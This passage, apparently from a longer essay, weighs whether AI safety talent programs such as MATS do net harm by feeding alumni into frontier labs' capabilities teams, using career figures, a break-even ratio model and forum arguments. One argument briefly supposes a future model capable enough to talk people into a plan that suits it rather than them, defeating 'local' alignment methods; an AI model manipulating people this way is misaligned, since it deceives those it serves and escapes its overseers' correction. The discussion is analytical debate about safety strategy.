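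Kidd then said that an independent analysis by a capable team was obviously preferable, and that he would pay for one himself if it weren't a conflict of interest. He doubts that many people are qualified to do it, because the ultimate goal is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. That is a good reason to be cautious about judging a fellow's eventual impact, but a much weaker reason not to look up where rejected applicants work.

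## The dispute over whether the pipeline helps or harms

A near-miss study could show that MATS had put someone on Anthropic's alignment team, but not whether that was good. People who share fears about advanced AI disagree on this. Defenders of the programs argue that because so few people work on safety, adding one person there matters far more than adding one to capabilities. Critics argue that the labs are creating the danger, and that sending them talented people helps them do it, whichever team those people join.

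### The argument from neglect

By 2023, some people in the field were complaining that training programs were growing too fast. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, responded to several of these complaints, including that the programs encouraged people who would end up advancing capabilities. He thought one more median fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy gains left and most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". On that view, MATS could send five people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety without doing net harm.

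Kidd thought MATS would come nowhere near that limit. MATS paid fellows much less than an industry internship would, advertised mainly in AI safety circles and asked applicants demanding questions about the subject. These barriers were meant to put off people who only wanted a career in AI. He considered even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort "very unlikely".

That prediction now looks too optimistic. If MATS's later career records apply to its first four programs, about 16 of their alumni, or four per program, went into capabilities work. The barriers may also have weakened since. In 2026, MATS did not score empirical applicants separately on wanting to reduce catastrophic risk, although their written answers may still have revealed that motivation.

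Kidd also believed that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was a graduate student in a technical subject. This fits awkwardly with his later argument that MATS mainly speeds up people who were already likely to succeed in AI safety. If a fellow was heading for an ordinary AI job, MATS may have moved them from capabilities work to safety, a better result than the ratio implies. If the fellow was heading for safety anyway, MATS saved them some time but also gave them skills and contacts that a capabilities team would want. Both kinds of fellow surely exist, and the balance between them was given too little weight in the 2023 argument.

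### The 2026 debate and the new ratio

The argument resumed in March 2026 with *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), which urged more people to work on bringing others into the field. Asya Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds MATS, BlueDot and many university groups and that gave away over $150 million in 2025. She starts from the claim that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on AI risk for life has almost doubled their own impact.

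The multiplier depends on programs actually changing people's careers. Bergal's main evidence that they do is her team's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including some lab employees. When asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named a program or organization that her team funded, a quarter named a university group, and 20% named 80,000 Hours. Six people (2%) named MATS, which was still small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that the field would have grown much less without such efforts, though 80,000 Hours is one of the influences people named.

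Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the programs themselves, and that respondents may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind when answering. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem for the dispute about harm, because a survey of people doing promising work on catastrophic risks will mostly miss anyone who was drawn into AI by a program and then left for a capabilities team.

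In an appendix, Bergal accepts that this work can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating potential allies or empowering people who make things worse. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor later convicted of fraud. The appendix doesn't mention people going on to join capabilities teams, which a reader soon asked about.

Another reader defended the programs with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the fellows went into capabilities. Someone who refers to MATS's graduates as "our alumni", almost certainly Kidd, then revised his break-even point, saying that one new median safety researcher would offset about 100 new median capabilities researchers, though he also considered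 10 a reasonable answer. He contrasted this with MATS's record of eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities.

Kidd didn't explain why his estimate had risen at least tenfold from 2023. A simple model shows what could move it. Suppose each extra person matters less as their field grows, in inverse proportion to its size. Then the number of capabilities recruits that one safety recruit offsets is:

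R = (N_c ÷ N_s) × (V_s ÷ V_c)

N_c and N_s are the numbers of people working on capabilities and safety, V_s is the good done by doubling the safety workforce, and V_c is the harm done by doubling the capabilities workforce. In the reader's example N_c ÷ N_s is 10, so R is 10 if the two doublings matter equally. R would be 100 if they mattered equally and capabilities had 100 times as many people as safety, or if the ratio stayed at 10 and doubling the safety workforce did ten times as much good as doubling the capabilities workforce did harm.

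The gap has probably widened. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd says that frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year since an influential 2022 memo warned against "mass movement building" in AI safety. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, the number of people working full-time on AI risk rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, or about 50% a year. If both rates held over the three years between Kidd's estimates, his original 5 to 10 would have become roughly 12 to 80. This calculation is crude because company headcounts include sales and support staff, but growth could explain much of the change.

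The weak point in both estimates is that they are based on the median capabilities researcher. Two of the three capabilities workers in the 2024 analysis by MATS did pretraining at Anthropic, which hardly counts as "pointless stuff". If one such person speeds up AI progress as much as ten median capabilities researchers, the break-even point falls from 100 to 10, and Kidd's 2023 estimate falls to one or less.

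### Testing the ratio on MATS's alumni

Even on the low estimates, MATS is well above break-even if its figures for the share of alumni working in safety (80%), in capabilities (10%) and at AI companies (27%) are accurate. The result depends mainly on how we count the roughly 17% of alumni who do safety work at those companies.

| Safety work at an AI company counts as | Alumni who help, per 100 | Alumni who harm, per 100 | Ratio | Ratio if 7 to 27 do safety work at companies |
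|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as safety work elsewhere | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Nothing | 63 | 10 | 6.3 to 1 | 5.3 to 7.3 |
| As bad as capabilities work | 63 | 27 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.4 to 4.3 |

The first row assumes that a safety researcher at Anthropic does as much good as one at Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute. The second assumes that lab safety work makes no difference, perhaps because the lab would have found someone equally good. The third assumes that such work helps the lab build more powerful models as much as a capabilities job would. All three assume that "AI companies" means frontier labs and that all safety alumni elsewhere do some good, and equally so.

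In the first row, MATS does net harm only if one capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. Kidd thought in 2023 that the harm was at most a fifth as large as the good, so he would have to be wrong by a factor of 40 for MATS to do net harm. In the third row the threshold is only 2.3 times, and someone who thinks the labs are the main source of danger could easily believe that a lab hire does more harm than that.

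The result also depends on how many alumni outside the labs do useful work. A contributor to the 2026 thread called most current alignment work "useless" and said the same of most work in any field. If a lab hire does as much harm as a useful researcher elsewhere does good, the third row turns negative once fewer than 43% of the 63 are useful. Someone pessimistic about both the labs and outside research can therefore oppose MATS without disputing its figures.

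Anthropic's fellowship does much worse under the third assumption, because over 35% of its past fellows joined the company to work on safety. The ratio would be less than two to one even if all the others had gone into safety work elsewhere.

### The case against sending people to the labs

The bluntest objection was a reply to a post by one of Bergal's colleagues praising fellowships. "I basically think Horizon is good, but recruiting for Anthropic is bad," a reader wrote. Horizon places fellows in US policy jobs. The reader wouldn't have been surprised if talent programs did more harm than good overall. Someone who cited MATS's 80/10/27 split in reply called the worry legitimate and thought 10% in capabilities was still too high. They were also nervous about safety staff at AI companies, but guessed that such staff did more good than harm.

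A second critic used to favor placing safety people at labs, and in 2016 thought it was worth trying at OpenAI, because the companies were small enough for newcomers to shape their standards and culture. The critic thinks this changed with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, because the companies then had a method that worked, an extremely valuable product and competitors to beat, so a new safety hire could no longer expect to change their direction.

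Other critics say people who take lab jobs underestimate how far money, power and prestige will affect their judgment. Almost everyone expects to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, which can't be true of everyone. The Carnegie Mellon student who became more sympathetic to lab work after one day of a retreat is a small example, though good arguments could have had the same effect. If the critics are right, counting alumni on safety teams overstates the pipeline's benefit, because some of them will later do different work or defend decisions they would once have opposed.

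Labs also hire safety researchers away from nonprofits and universities. One commenter listed nine people, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who had worked full-time on safety at one before Anthropic hired them, but expected to be wrong about a couple of names. Another thought Anthropic had done massive damage to the supply of researchers for the rest of the field. A hire by Anthropic can therefore be a loss for a nonprofit but would not change the programs' figures, since the person works in AI safety before and after.

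In the thread under Bergal's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, proposed judging programs by whether they funnel people into "places where the incentives will point towards building more powerful AI systems" or into places that reward them for helping others accurately understand what is going on. He also counted it against a program if its participants mainly became more powerful themselves. He called this only his best short test, but thought it was possible to predict which kinds of program would be very good for the world and which would be very bad.

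A job on a lab's safety team fails that test, however good the research, because the employer makes money from more powerful models. Applying the test gives roughly the third row of the table. If it also ruled out the 10% of alumni who co-founded startups, and none of them are among the 27% at AI companies, the ratio would fall to 53 to 37, or 1.4 to 1. Habryka didn't extend the test to startups, and several of them, such as Apollo Research, evaluate models rather than build them. His own organization does the kind of work his test favors, which is a reason for some caution but not an argument against the test.

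A more technical objection applies to safety research itself. A contributor to the same thread distinguished alignment that is "locally" robust from alignment that is "asymptotically" robust. A locally aligned model behaves well at its current level of ability and in situations like those its developers have tested. An asymptotically aligned one would go on behaving well as it became overwhelmingly more capable than people. The argument goes like this:

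1. Most lab safety work, and much of MATS's, aims at local alignment.
2. A model that behaves better is safer to sell and can take on more important tasks, so the lab uses the improvement to deploy it more widely.
3. If labs always deploy slightly beyond what they can make safe, better local alignment never produces a margin of safety.
4. Eventually a model becomes capable enough to talk people into a plan that suits it and not them, and local methods fail when they matter most.

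The commenter thought progress of this kind might be mostly "backfire", though they no longer believed the most extreme version of this view, in which training models to flatter users less, for example, counts as capabilities work. The objection also applies outside the labs, because nonprofits and independent researchers work on local alignment too, so even the third row of the table would be too generous. But the commenter didn't think MATS was obviously wrong to work on the nearer problem, which is already very hard.

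The last objection, from another participant, is that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of early efforts to get people to take the risk of human extinction seriously. Anthropic is the clearest case, since its founders were worried about catastrophic risk and people who shared that worry provided much of its early funding. The participant concluded that capacity building has probably been "strongly net negative to date" if all three foundings count, but wasn't sure that they should.

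This argument is a problem for any defense based on the number of people in each kind of job. A few founders can do more to speed up AI than hundreds of ordinary capabilities researchers, so a program could send far more alumni into safety than into capabilities work and still do great harm through one of them. Headcounts can also understate benefits. Marius Hobbhahn, who credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, counts as one person among the 80%.

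### What defenders reply

Habryka, who is himself critical of much capacity building, gave the main reply to the argument about the labs' founding. He argued that anyone who counts the labs as a product of the early movement must count the movement's benefits just as broadly. In his view, the movement has a long public record of taking the problem seriously for unselfish reasons, and it is one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm of speeding up AI, but he also found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been bad.

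Bergal is more confident, and thinks the acceleration lost the world little useful time. Without the movement, she argues, people would be "facing these risks more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". Nobody can observe a world without the movement, so her claim and the opposite one both depend on judgment about how soon someone else would have built large language models.

Her argument about the future is stronger. So much money and talent now flow into AI for other reasons that a fellowship can add little to capabilities. If 10% of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by 2026 were in capabilities, that would be about 45 people, less than half a percent of the 10,000 capabilities researchers in the reader's example. The 80% in safety would be about 357 people, or 12% of a field of 3,000. The comparison is weaker for someone on a leading pretraining team, but it leaves another founding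 like Anthropic's as the main worry, and starting a frontier lab now takes far more money than it did in 2021.

Defenders also doubt that safety research speeds up AI much, because people at the labs who aim directly at profit and capability should be better at achieving them than safety researchers are. One commenter thought safety-minded people had probably sped up AI substantially in the past, but by doing capabilities work. On this view the first row of the table is right, and the programs should focus on shrinking the 10%.

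Some defenders see a benefit even in that 10%. The reader who gave the 500-person example argued that a capabilities researcher who understands the risks is more likely to respond to new evidence and move to safety. The reader acknowledged that such people could misuse what they had learned from safety research, but expected the effect to be slightly good. No published career records show how often alumni move from capabilities to safety.

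The case for joining a lab's safety team rests mostly on the judgment of people who have done it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes moving to Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the risk of AI systems seeking power. His new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He thought working there might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well, but he wasn't confident. He didn't come through a fellowship, but many fellows face the same choice. A better-designed character could make Claude both safer and more popular with customers, so his job could go in any row of the table.

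At least one member of Anthropic's staff argues that if the company slowed down, competitors who don't believe in the risks would be pleased, and would find it easier to win the race and to recruit. This supports having safety-minded people at the frontier only if Anthropic does something there that its competitors wouldn't. The argument also comes from someone with a career and probably money invested in the company.

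Not all of the pipeline's funders want more alumni at labs. Bergal thinks many recent hires at Anthropic's safety teams, and at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, could do more good by founding or joining organizations that train others. In her thread, someone with views close to Habryka's hoped that recent recruitment efforts would produce few new lab employees and called that "a plus not a minus". Bergal sees a better use for people with several good options, while the commenter thinks labs are a bad destination in themselves, but both would send the next talented fellow somewhere else.

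Two other criticisms in the thread concern drawbacks that a safety-to-capabilities ratio leaves out. One reader had met dozens of people with careers in areas such as public health who felt pressed to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. Another predicted that about half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Bergal replied that even some university students do useful work within a year, which would still be in time if AI timelines are short. If the prediction is right, programs would do less good and less harm, because alumni who can't contribute to safety research probably can't contribute to capabilities research either.

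### Which disagreements data could settle

Several parts of the dispute are factual. A record of each MATS alumnus's employer and team over time would replace the estimate of 17 with a count, show whether labs recruit alumni from nonprofits or mainly hire new people, and test the claim that lab jobs change people. If a tenth of the alumni on lab safety teams moved to capabilities each year and everyone else stayed put, the ratio would fall from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1 after three years. These records would detect a drift that size once a program had a few hundred alumni.

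The same records could test Kidd's claim that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, if they included applicants who were narrowly rejected. In Bergal's post, Neel Nanda says he expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before a year of AI safety internships led him to Anthropic and eventually Google DeepMind. He was never a MATS fellow, but if many fellows resemble him, the pipeline adds people to AI as well as moving them between teams.

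Alumni data can't show whether today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems. Whether a lab's alignment researcher belongs in the first or third row of the table depends on that forecast. Experts could judge whether the alumni's research is aimed at current products or future systems, but people who disagree about the forecast would probably disagree about the research too. Habryka has said he is happy to register predictions about which kinds of program will turn out badly. If he and Bergal both made dated predictions and agreed on how to measure "badly", the results would at least show whose judgment was better.

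Estimating the harm of bringing powerful AI forward by a month requires both a forecast and a judgment about values, since it depends on how someone weighs the benefits of earlier AI against the risk of catastrophe. Others believe it is wrong to work for a company that endangers everyone, so they would object to the 17 in every 100 alumni who work at labs even if all of them did excellent safety research.
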